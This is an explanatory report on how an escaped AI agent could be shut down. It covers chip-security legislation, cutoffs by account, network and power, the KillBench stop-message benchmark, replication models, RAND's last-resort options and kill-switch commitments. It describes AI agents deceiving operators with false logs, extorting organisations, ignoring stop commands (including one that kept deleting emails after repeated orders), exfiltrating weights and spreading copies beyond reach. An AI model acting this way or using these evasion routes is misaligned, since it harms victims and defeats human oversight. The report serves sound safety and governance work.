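US lawmakers are close to requiring security measures for exported AI chips, though to catch smugglers rather than to stop AI systems. The Chip Security Act was introduced in May 2025, and a House committee approved a version in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

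*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text of the bill, which would give the Commerce Department a year from the bill becoming law to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted an exported chip. The department could choose the mechanism, and the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists on-site audits, certification by a US company that it still controls the chips, and location checks by "ping". A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away.

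The chip industry opposed the bill. In March its US trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Even if Nvidia can track its chips, building a lock that can withstand attack is harder.

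Beijing objected in July when lawmakers moved to add this bill and two other export measures to the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes the move as a new escalation in the US-China technology rivalry. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the final approval needed to add the three measures to the defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law.

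The Commerce Department's choice of mechanism would determine whether the law brings a chip-level off switch closer. Ping checks need secure firmware and a way for each chip to prove its identity, both of which an operating licence would also need. Audits and company certificates require no change to the chip.

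## Can its accounts, network or electricity be cut from outside?

Almost no AI chips have a built-in lock, so for now an outsider who wants to stop an AI has to cut off its accounts, network or electricity. These often belong to someone other than the AI's developer, and cutting them off may also affect people who have nothing to do with the AI.

### Who holds the switches

Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches by "intervention level", from the chips and buildings an AI runs on to the software and networks it acts through. They call the people with technical control of a switch its "intervention owners". Cutoffs at the same level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network company can block one address or cut the connections between many addresses, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. The table applies this scheme to an agent in a data centre.

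| Level | Who holds the switch | Narrow cutoff | Broad cutoff | What else the broad cutoff stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer, or whoever hosts the model | Close one customer's access | Stop the model everywhere | Every other customer's work with that model |
| Accounts | Cloud provider, firms whose systems the agent uses | Revoke one key | Reset every login at a firm | The firm's staff and ordinary software |
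| Network | Data-centre operator, network carriers | Block one address | Disconnect the building | Every tenant's online services |
| Hardware | Data-centre operator | Switch off one server | Switch off the building | Every tenant's computing |
| Electricity | Utility, grid operator | Disconnect one building | Disconnect a district | Homes, shops and hospitals nearby |

Before ordering a shutdown, officials need to know where the incident is coming from, which cutoff would end it with the least disruption, and how to reach the owner of that cutoff. Narrower cutoffs affect fewer bystanders but require more information. Responders can't revoke a key without knowing which key the agent is using, but they can disconnect a building if they know only that the agent is somewhere inside. Large AI systems also run on many servers at once, so there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios puts it.

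### An agent in a rented data centre

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder with six rungs, ending with the costliest and least precise:

1. detect the problem through monitoring;
2. revoke the agent's credentials or disconnect it from the network voluntarily;
3. shut down the model;
4. shut down the data centre;
5. compel network companies to disconnect it;
6. cut off its grid electricity.

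They apply the ladder to an imagined case of moderate danger, because officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model, trains it further for commercial hacking work, and runs it as an agent in a colocation data centre, a building whose owner rents out space, power and cooling. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than defenders can respond.

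Monitoring fails because the agent gives the firm false logs. Readings from a traffic meter outside the agent's control would be harder to falsify, but this firm's business is connecting to other people's computers, so even accurate readings might look normal.

To revoke the agent's credentials, responders must get the services that accept them to refuse them. In the scenario, the agent has created extra credentials under the firm's verified billing account, and nobody has a complete list. If it holds 300 and responders have an independent 99 percent chance of finding each one, the chance that they find them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. One missed credential may be enough for the agent to create more.

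Responders could instead cancel every credential an organisation has issued and readmit known users one at a time. They wouldn't need a list of the agent's credentials, but a hospital that did this would lock out its own staff. The affected organisations would also have to coordinate, since the agent could use its access to one organisation to get back into another.

The developer doesn't host the model and so can't shut it down. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no operational control over the agent or its servers. Cancelling the licence might put the firm in breach of contract, but the servers would keep running.

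The owner of the data centre has the best chance of stopping this agent, because it controls the building's power, cables and doors. But Colgan and colleagues warn that a data-centre operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised. In this case the tenant pays its bills, nothing in its logs looks suspicious, and it could sue if the operator switched it off by mistake. A court order would settle whether to switch it off, but getting one would take time.

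Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why officials might end up considering cutting power through the electricity grid. The developer may be unwilling to act, or unable to. The AI may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer. Or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable AI could cause all four by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people in charge, so these failures could easily occur together. So far, the evidence they cite from real agents covers only avoiding detection during tests and using credentials that the operators didn't know about.

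### Cutting the network

Disconnecting a server from the network leaves it running, which preserves its memory for investigators and makes a mistaken disconnection easy to reverse. A cooperative data-centre operator can do this by unplugging the tenant's network cables.

Without the operator's help, officials would have to compel the companies that carry the building's network traffic, and the exchanges where their networks meet, to cut it off. Colgan and colleagues point out that this could involve many private parties, that missing one connection could defeat the effort, and that the existing legal powers are ill-suited, untested or both. But a building has far fewer network lines than the agent has credentials. If there are six lines and officials have a 99 percent chance of cutting each, they have a 94 percent chance of cutting all six.

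Blocking the agent's internet addresses is less disruptive but easier to get around, because the agent can relay its traffic through a computer it has hacked. For the same reason, the addresses that victims see may not show which building the agent is running in. Colgan and colleagues add that running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so the sites where an agent could be running are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those where it could have been trained.

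Any programs the agent has left on other people's machines can keep running after the agent is isolated, though it can no longer direct them.

### When the grid power goes

At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a high-voltage line in northern Virginia failed, apparently because of badly tightened bolts. Data centres in the area responded by switching to their own backup power. According to *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), this took about 3,800 megawatts of load off the grid. That was nearly 4 percent of the load on the system run by PJM, which manages the grid from Washington to Chicago. The data centres returned to grid power within 30 minutes.

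The same area had similar events, of about 1,500 megawatts each, in July 2024 and February 2025. The American Public Power Association notes that the customers' own controls, not utility equipment, disconnected the load in 2024. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reports that the load stayed off the grid for hours because staff at many sites had to switch back to it by hand.

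An engineer writing in POWER describes how a data centre switches to backup power. An electronic switch operates within a fraction of an alternating-current cycle, batteries take over, and the generators receive a signal to start. The facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction". A utility that cut off a data centre's power to stop an AI would set off the same sequence.

The table gives typical figures for how long each source lasts. They vary a lot between sites.

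| Power source | Time to take over | How long it lasts at full load | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | Milliseconds | 5 to 15 minutes | Open a breaker between the batteries and the servers |
| Diesel generators | Up to a minute | 1 to 3 days, longer with fuel deliveries | Stop the engines or wait for the fuel to run out |
| On-site gas power plant | Already running | As long as gas arrives | Shut down the plant or close the gas supply |

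These times are much longer if only part of the site is running. A 20-megawatt data centre with two days of fuel can generate 960 megawatt-hours. If only 1 megawatt of servers running the AI stayed on, the same fuel could last up to 40 days, and batteries that last ten minutes at full load could last more than three hours.

Ten minutes is enough time for an agent with a fast connection to send out model weights. A one-terabyte file takes 80 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second line. Responders should therefore disconnect the network before they cut the power.

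Some server rooms have an emergency power-off button, usually near the exit, so that staff or firefighters can quickly cut the electricity. A properly installed button also disconnects the batteries from the servers, so the generators can't keep them running. But someone has to get into the building and press it, and it may cover only one room. Many operators avoid these buttons because an accidental press shuts down every customer's servers in the room.

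Disabling the cooling is another possible way to shut down the servers. NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* describes cooling equipment as critical to a data centre's operation. Without it, densely packed AI servers can overheat within minutes, and they normally slow down or switch themselves off to prevent damage. But the generators usually power the cooling too, so someone would have to disable it on site.

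A data centre with its own power plant may have no grid connection to cut. Reason's *Data centers use lots of electricity* (2026) describes a bill, the DATA Act, that would make it easier to build private power supplies separate from the grid. At a site with a gas plant, the way to cut power from outside would be to close a valve on the pipeline, which a gas company would own.

The event of July 2026 suggests that suddenly cutting off a single data centre wouldn't seriously destabilise the grid. Voltage and frequency rose, but PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability. A 100-megawatt data centre uses less than a thirtieth of the demand PJM lost that morning. The greater harm would be to other tenants. Dominion, the local utility, claims that northern Virginia's two main clusters of data centres process 70 percent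 of the world's internet traffic. That seems too high, but shutting down a whole cluster would clearly affect many people who had never used the AI.

### Could officials lawfully pull the plug?

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut an escaped AI's electricity. They identify five ways an order to do so could fail, including failure to find the hardware, backup power that keeps it running, and uncertainty about the law and which institution should act.

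The strongest federal power over electricity in an emergency is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* says it gives the Department of Energy broad discretion to require almost any temporary change to how the US electricity system operates. On that reading, the department could perhaps order a utility to disconnect a data centre.

The wording leaves it unclear whether an order could disconnect a customer. It covers "temporary connections" and the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity, but doesn't mention disconnection. The regulations, which PJM (2024) reproduces, apply to organisations that own or operate equipment for generating, transmitting or distributing electricity. A data centre that only buys electricity doesn't clearly fit that description, so the order would probably have to go to its utility.

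The data centre could then challenge the order in court. More conventional uses of this authority have already led to lawsuits. *The President and the Power Grid* discusses an order concerning the Campbell power plant, which state and federal regulators had already decided customers didn't need.

In 2026 the department used section 202(c) to deal with data centres, but in a way that would keep an AI running. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that in January the energy secretary, Chris Wright, began issuing orders that let grid operators move large users onto backup generators. In early July, PJM told data centres to be ready to switch within 15 minutes, but it didn't have to make them switch. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports another order in October. These orders free up grid electricity for other customers while the data centres keep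 working.

US states have most of the authority over electricity sales to final customers. Bloomberg Government's *PJM Tackling Data Center Demand Requires Federal, State Juggling* reports that the grid operator PJM considered ordering cuts aimed at data centres during shortages, but dropped the idea after objections that it intruded on the states' authority. PJM acknowledged that it couldn't curtail data centres' power without the states' cooperation, according to a news report reposted on Slashdot. *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reports that in October federal regulators rejected a plan to make data centres bear more of the burden of shortages. If a grid operator can't easily cut off data centres to prevent a blackout, it would probably also struggle to cut one off to shut down an AI system.

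Utilities can usually disconnect customers over unpaid bills or dangerous wiring, but the firm in the scenario pays its bills and has safe wiring. Colgan and colleagues therefore think that if private companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic option is to go to court. They regard the grid as "at best a weak backstop". They also say that proposals for new shutdown powers concentrate on who decides to stop a system and neglect how to stop it.

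New reliability rules might at least help officials work out whom to call. NERC, which sets standards for the North American grid, has drafted a requirement that owners and operators of large computing sites register. According to Wharton's presentation, the threshold is 50 megawatts for sites with a high-voltage connection. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals on data centres and similar loads to the federal energy regulator in November. But an agent like the one in the scenario might need only a few rented racks, at a site well below the threshold.

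### Stop messages for agents to read

The organisations under attack in the scenario can't switch off the agent's servers, but they control their own websites. Lee and colleagues built a benchmark, KillBench, to test whether text on a web page can halt an agent partway through a harmful task.

The benchmark has 550 harmful requests of eight kinds, including harassment, collecting personal data and scanning websites for weaknesses. Each request uses one of ten known tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. The stop message appears on the second page the agent opens. Lee and colleagues tested Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4, Qwen3.6 and a version of Qwen with its safety training removed.

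They tried four messages. One was a direct command to halt, and another was a legal notice citing computer-crime laws. A third, AutoGuard, came from an automated search for text that leads a model to conclude its task is illegitimate. The last was a string of characters optimised to make a model refuse, which worked less than 4 percent of the time on average. The table shows how often the two best messages stopped an agent as soon as it read them, excluding agents that had already refused the task.

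| Type of agent | Direct command | AutoGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Reads text only | 63% | 57% |
| Also sees images of the page | 71% | 70% |
| Safety training removed | 36% | 39% |
| Told beforehand to ignore stop messages | 8% | 16% |

The results depended heavily on the model. AutoGuard had a 98 percent success rate in stopping the image-reading version of Grok-4.3. Averaged over all the messages and types of agent, the success rate was 46 percent for GPT-5.2 and only 9 percent for Gemma 4. The legal notice worked 23 percent of the time on average and almost never stopped the model without safety training.

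Messages that stopped harmful agents also stopped useful ones. GPT-5.2 completed 79 percent of a set of harmless tasks with no message, 22 percent with AutoGuard, and less than 1 percent with the direct command. A website could limit the damage by putting the message only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or account settings.

These rates are probably higher than a real website would achieve, because Lee and colleagues made sure every agent that reached the second page received the message. A real agent might never open the right page, or might use a program that strips out stop messages before the model sees them. Lee and colleagues also ran each test only once and didn't measure whether the agents would have succeeded in doing harm.

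The bottom row of the table is the most relevant to loss of control. A single instruction to ignore stop messages cut AutoGuard's success rate from 57 to 16 percent. The agents in KillBench were following a harmful user's request and had no goal of their own that being stopped would keep them from achieving. An agent with such a goal might ignore the message without being told to.

An average success rate can hide this problem. Suppose 90 out of 100 runaway agents are misdirected and 10 are determined to continue. A message that stops 80 percent of the misdirected agents and 5 percent of the determined ones will stop about 73 of the 100, but nine or ten of the determined agents will still be running.

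Typed instructions may not stop an agent, even when they come from its own user. In early 2026 Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure AI agents behave as intended, saw her agent start mass-deleting her emails. It kept going after she told it several times to stop, so she halted it from outside, according to Fortune (2026).

### Which cutoffs can fire automatically?

A company can automate a cutoff if it controls the equipment, has the right to use it, and can tolerate mistaken cutoffs. A developer that runs an agent itself can usually meet all three conditions for revoking that single agent's keys or pausing it. Axios reports that, since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has been working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Stopping a model for every customer is also technically easy to automate, but doing so by mistake would cause much more harm.

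In a rented data centre, the lease could let the operator disconnect the tenant's racks, for example when an agreed sensor trips or when the tenant's permission to run expires. If the lease also protected the operator from being sued over a false trip, the operator would have much less reason to hesitate.

Some electricity contracts already contain similar terms. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* describes a Hydro-Québec tariff under which the utility can, with two hours' notice, make cryptocurrency miners cut their demand to 5 percent of its recent peak for up to 300 hours a year. Google has agreed with US utilities to reduce its data centres' demand by up to 1 gigawatt at critical times. A two-hour delay would be acceptable when shutting down an agent that has been extorting money for weeks, but far too long if the agent is copying its weights.

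A contract meant to stop an AI should require the servers themselves to lose power, using a breaker between the batteries and the racks. If it only required lower demand on the grid, a data centre could comply by starting its generators. The operator should also keep the AI's racks separate from those that serve hospitals or banks, so that a false trip does less damage. The essay on the energy sector suggests that data centres declare in advance which work they can interrupt.

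In *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, Rosenfeld (2026) calls for mechanical breakers with no internet connection on the power inputs of important equipment. An AI couldn't hack such a breaker remotely, but it might be able to fool the sensor that trips it. Rosenfeld intends the breakers to cut power to the whole internet. A false trip would do so much harm that automating the shutdown would be hard to justify.

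People have to decide whether to force a network disconnection or cut grid power, and a court probably has to be involved if the owner objects. A US judge can sometimes issue a temporary order within a day, without first hearing from the other side. Officials could save time by preparing the paperwork and keeping an up-to-date list of data-centre operators and network carriers. If the lease already lets the operator isolate the suspect racks automatically, the agent can stay disconnected while the court decides whether to switch it off.

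## What if copies are running where the trigger does not reach?

A trigger cannot stop a copy running on hardware outside the trigger's control. Disconnecting racks or cutting the power at one site stops only the copies running there, and chip locks help only on chips that have them.

### How a system outlives its machine

An agent could send out its own weights and run them elsewhere, but it may not need to. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) points out that an agent could use stolen access keys to run more agents on a commercial AI service, or break into a computer and install an openly released model there. It could also recruit agents that are already running, as in the OpenAI incident.

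Openly released models are a particular problem because anyone can download them and nobody can recall them. An agent that uses one to start a successor has to send out only its notes and instructions, which might fill a few megabytes. A limit on outgoing data that would catch a one-terabyte file of weights would miss a transfer that small. The successor wouldn't be an exact copy, but it could carry on the same work.

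An agent might also rent servers in another country. The foreign provider could switch them off as easily as a domestic one, but it would first have to learn of the problem, identify the right customer and agree to act.

Some of an agent's work can continue even when no copy is running. A scheduled program keeps sending messages after the agent that wrote it has stopped, and a freelancer the agent hired online may finish the job without knowing the client is gone.

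*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that AI agents can already do both, though current systems may have no lasting motive to do so. The paper predicts that containment will become much harder once self-replication works on cheap, widely available hardware.

### Doubling every six hours

Suppose one copy escapes and the number of copies doubles every six hours. If the trigger fires after 48 hours, 2⁸ = 256 copies will be running, and if it fires a day later, there will be 4,096. The shutdown also has to reach nearly all of them. If it stopped 99 percent of the 4,096, the remaining 41 would grow back to 4,096 in about 40 hours.

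That assumes nobody removes any copies. The table shows the average number of copies if defenders find and stop a fixed share of them after each doubling.

| Share removed after each doubling | Copies after 48 hours | Copies after 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 4,096 |
| 25% | 26 | 130 |
| 40% | 4 | 9 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.07 |

Defenders therefore have to remove copies faster than new ones appear, but they don't have to find every copy at once. Even slower removal gives them a lot more time.

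Crawley and Tanaka describe this balance with a simple model. Each agent's attempt to add more agents succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ agents on average. During the time an attempt takes, the population loses a fraction μ of its members, because they run out of money, lose access or get caught. The population grows if:

κq > μ

If each successful attempt adds two agents and 10 percent of agents disappear in the time an attempt takes, the population grows when more than 5 percent of attempts succeed. This threshold is the same for any number of agents, as long as they work alone.

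Cooperation changes this, because a larger group that shares its discoveries is more likely to succeed. Suppose a successful joint attempt doubles the group, and the group loses 20 percent of its members during each attempt. A group of 10 that succeeds 10 percent of the time shrinks by 10 percent per attempt on average, while a group of 100 that succeeds 30 percent of the time grows by 10 percent. A shutdown that cut the group from 100 to 10 could therefore start a decline even though it missed the remaining 10.

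This result is hopeful for a trigger with limited reach, but nobody knows where the threshold lies for real agents. Crawley and Tanaka present their model as a framework for discussion, not a source of precise predictions. The ten survivors might also be the best hidden, in which case defenders would remove them more slowly than the rest. Safety tests on a few agents wouldn't reveal the threshold, so Crawley and Tanaka suggest that developers run gradually larger groups in controlled environments and measure how the groups' hacking ability grows.

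### What slows the copies down

A large model that keeps copying itself soon runs short of hardware. If each copy needs a server with eight AI chips, 4,096 copies need about 33,000 chips and 41 megawatts of electricity. Another two days of doubling would take more than eight million chips. The owners of those chips would probably notice long before then that their own work had stopped. A model small enough for a home computer could run on far more machines, but would usually be less capable.

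Copies that don't have their own chips need money or stolen access. If each agent cost $75 a day to run, 4,096 agents would cost about $307,000 a day at companies that host models. If the copies use stolen keys, the keys' owner gets the bill and has a good reason to cancel the keys.

Identity checks at banks and cloud providers are another obstacle. The models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested in 2025 failed a simulated check completely, but those models are well out of date. An agent could also pay a person to pass the check for it, or trick someone into doing so.

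Growth may also make the copies easier to find, since 4,096 of them leave more traces than four. Crawley and Tanaka leave this out of their basic model, where each agent's risk of removal stays the same, but they note that a larger population might face more detection.

### Tracking down the copies

Barnett and colleagues' 2025 paper on halting dangerous AI has an appendix on emergency shutdown. Responders would first identify the hardware the AI is running on, for example from its internet address. Watermarks (hidden patterns in AI-generated text) and programs that detect AI-generated text might help. If the AI has reached only a few data centres, people can locate them and switch them off. If it is running on home computers or a network of hacked machines, finding it could be "effectively impossible".

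To slow the spread, the appendix suggests that cloud providers, online financial services and freelance job sites verify their customers' identities, or at least check that their customers are human. Security teams could look for weaknesses in widely used software before an AI exploits them. Publicity campaigns could ask people not to cooperate with an escaped AI, and might reach freelancers who don't know who their client is.

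Barnett and colleagues don't know whether it is technically possible to shut down an AI that has spread across personal computers. They only suggest researching options such as shutting down parts of the electricity grid or using electromagnetic weapons or far-reaching cyber weapons. They also want circuit breakers in stock markets, power grids and supply chains to keep one failure from causing others, which would limit the damage even if nobody found the copies.

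*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which current and former US officials, along with researchers, played the president's national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later the players learn that AI agents carried it out and are spreading through computers worldwide. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then.

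Not knowing who was responsible made the choice harder. Players wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if China had launched the attack, but wanted China's help in locking down networks if an AI had escaped, and they could hardly do both. Some responses made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. The players wanted a plan, written before the crisis, for identifying, tracking and shutting down affected systems, including robots. Some thought the off switches would have to be physically built in, and many of the robots might come from foreign manufacturers.

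### RAND's three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) assesses three drastic measures against an AI that has spread around the world and threatens humanity. Vermeer chose measures that could have global reach and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice.

One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space. The electromagnetic pulse from each explosion would induce high voltages in wires and could damage the electronics attached to them. A single explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then, many of the AI's computers might survive, because a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold and large data centres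 may have similar protection.

The electricity grid is more exposed than the data centres, so the pulse could cripple the power and communications that people need to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable and that, where the targets are known, cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better.

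Shutting down the internet could keep copies from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- Stop the largest networks from telling other networks how to reach them. The United States would need control of nearly all of these networks at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- Turn off the 13 root servers at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them are based in the United States and the others are in allied countries, so this may be the most practical method. But stored copies of the directory would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
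- Physically disconnect the places where networks meet and the cables under the sea. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but more than 1,000 exchanges exist, and satellites and private lines would still work.

Any of these would disrupt finance, emergency services, traffic control and the armed forces without removing the AI from the computers it already occupies. People would then have to organise the removal without the internet. The AI might also find routes that ordinary users can't. The shutdown could therefore harm people more than it hinders the AI.

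Vermeer's remaining option is to release "digital vermin", software that would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the AI needs. The vermin would have to adapt faster than the AI could remove them. Vermeer would ideally give them a kill switch, but treats it as optional because the AI might find the switch and use it. This seems too relaxed, since a self-spreading program that nobody can stop would be a second loss of control.

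A "hunter/killer" AI would instead seek out the escaped AI and delete it. It might need as much independence as its target to win, and people could then lose control of it too. But it could have the use of whole data centres, while the escaped AI would have to find computers wherever it could. Vermeer thinks software is more likely to work than the other two options, but calls it highly speculative. Gruetzemacher thinks it is more useful for removing an AI that people have already contained, because it can't quickly cut off the power, networks and chips that the AI depends on.

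Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably can't reliably defeat an AI that has spread worldwide. He deliberately left out local measures and anything that would need long negotiations, so his conclusion doesn't rule out many smaller shutdowns in different countries at the same time. He expects countries that had planned together before the crisis to have more options.

### Costly or impossible

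Gruetzemacher distinguishes losses of control where recovery would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. Extremely costly cases need a plan for containing the AI, removing it and rebuilding. Such a plan is no use when recovery is impossible, so the only remedy is to act beforehand to make recovery possible.

For the extremely costly cases, Gruetzemacher sorts containment into three classes, with separate measures for a hostile AI and for an accident.

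| Class | Against a hostile AI | Against an accident | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating the system | Automatic kill switches, limits on what agents can reach, human approval | At most one data centre |
| 1 | Shutting down or dividing networks, denying the AI computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing a national network | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure |
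| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Widespread, probably affecting billions of people |

Gruetzemacher would use a class of measure only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the measure would cause. He expects few cases between Class 0 and Class 1, because an AI that has left one data centre has probably spread to many places, not two or three. A shutdown trigger at a single site is a Class 0 measure, so it is most useful before the AI leaves that site.

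There may also be a short period after the escape when containment is still fairly easy. Gruetzemacher describes a capable AI that has just become independent but still relies on a few identifiable computers. In the doubling example, this period is the first day, when there are at most 16 copies. A swarm of less capable agents on cloud servers and consumer devices is harder to remove, because Class 1 measures work only on infrastructure that the authorities can reach.

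Containment also has to last until people have removed the AI. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that splits its weights among many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when it finds reports that the restrictions are ending. The restarted AI would run very slowly, but it would have information about why its last attempt failed. If responders can't rule this out, they may have to replace equipment or keep some networks disconnected indefinitely.

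Responders might not know whether recovery would be costly or impossible. Someone who has found 200 copies can't tell whether 56 more exist or 50,000. It would make sense to act as if recovery were possible, at least with Class 0 measures, which do little harm if they fail. Class 2 measures are harder to justify on a guess, because they could hurt billions of people and still leave the AI running.

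### What has to exist beforehand

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that the world has to build the technical, legal and institutional means of shutting down dangerous AI before they are needed. They ask how far AI can spread before an off switch becomes infeasible, but leave the question open.

The most valuable preparation is to keep the first copy from leaving the developer's machines. A developer can automatically block large outgoing transfers from the machines that hold the weights, and should do so before running the model. Making models able to run only on particular hardware would also help, but Barnett and colleagues give this idea their lowest readiness rating.

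After openly releasing a model, a developer can no longer control where it runs. Barnett and Scher suggest asking whether the world could still carry out a shutdown if the model were openly available. If it couldn't, no trigger the developer builds after the release will help much.

If a copy gets out, responders will need help from companies unconnected to the developer. Their list of data-centre operators should include those abroad, and they should already have agreed with each major provider on what evidence is enough to isolate a customer. Barnett and Scher also ask whether each data centre has several independent ways to shut it down, in case one fails. Providers need to check customers' identities from the start, because they couldn't verify millions of existing customers within the first six hours.

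Providers will also need to know what to look for. A digital fingerprint of the weights would identify an exact copy, but not one the agent had altered slightly. The developer should also be ready to share the internet addresses, accounts and methods the agent has used. It will have that information only if it stored its logs where the agent couldn't alter them.

Hospitals, water companies and food suppliers need to be able to work for a while without outside networks. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be more willing to order a drastic shutdown if they know people can survive it. Preparing these services takes much longer than 48 hours, but it doesn't depend on knowing where the copies are, and it would also help in an ordinary blackout or cyberattack.

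## Who may order a shutdown, and what has been promised?

US developers of the most powerful AI models have no legal duty to maintain a working way to shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). For now, the public has to rely mainly on the companies' promises. Most of these are about which models a company will build or release next, and few are about shutting down a model that is already running.

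### What the companies have promised

A company pauses development when it stops training a more capable model or holds back a release. Its existing models keep running, so a pause does not stop an agent that has already escaped oversight. The company needs a kill switch or an automatic trigger to do that.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company couldn't keep below them. A company that kept this promise would presumably withdraw a model that turned out to be too dangerous. But the commitments are voluntary, and they don't specify who would order the withdrawal or how quickly.

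Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would halt further development of a model that reached "critical" capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework provides for pausing development or deployment if a model becomes dangerous before the safeguards are ready. In September 2025 the company added to the framework the risk that a model might interfere with people's ability to shut it down. Its main response to that risk was to review the safety case before a release or a large internal deployment.

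Anthropic came closer to promising a shutdown. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to withdrawing a released model if even interim safeguards were inadequate, and to deleting the weights if it couldn't secure them. Deletion would prevent theft, but after a loss of control it would also destroy evidence that investigators need. Anthropic rewrote the policy in early 2026 and dropped its flat promise to pause when safeguards fell short.

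None of these documents specifies a sensor reading at which a running model must stop without a human decision. The closest equivalents are practices that companies adopted after the incidents of 2026. Anthropic's classifier ends a single task when an agent tries to leave its test environment, and OpenAI is working on a way to end tests if nobody answers an alert. Both safeguards apply mainly to tests, and each company can weaken its own at any time.

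### A shutdown by export rules

The US government has already forced one company to withdraw its models, but probably under export rules. The Commerce Department hasn't published the legal basis for its June 2026 order to Anthropic. According to Lawfare, a website on national-security law, the department most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations. These cover technology as well as goods, and treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The department can impose a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation, by sending a company an "is informed" letter.

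Officials can use this power quickly, but it governs who may receive a technology, not whether anyone may run it. The June order, for example, would have let Anthropic keep serving Americans. Export rules would apply more clearly to a loss of control if the agent were sending its weights abroad. If the agent stayed on its developer's servers and no foreigner was using it, officials would struggle to argue that anything was being exported.

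### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a company to slow down or shut down an AI system. The bill's sponsors are Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican.

The bill applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through an online service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

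The revenue test could leave a gap if "such technology" means one particular model. A model released in March would have no revenue from the previous year, so its developer wouldn't be covered until the following January at the earliest, and by then the company might have replaced the model. If the phrase includes the company's earlier models, there is no gap. DHS could settle the meaning, because the bill requires it to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

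Also within 90 days, DHS would have to require each covered company to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

The list doesn't include stopping a training run, revoking the system's own credentials or disconnecting it from the network. It also sets no time limit for a shutdown and requires no drills. DHS would have to consider a graduated approach that includes slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, and moving services to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

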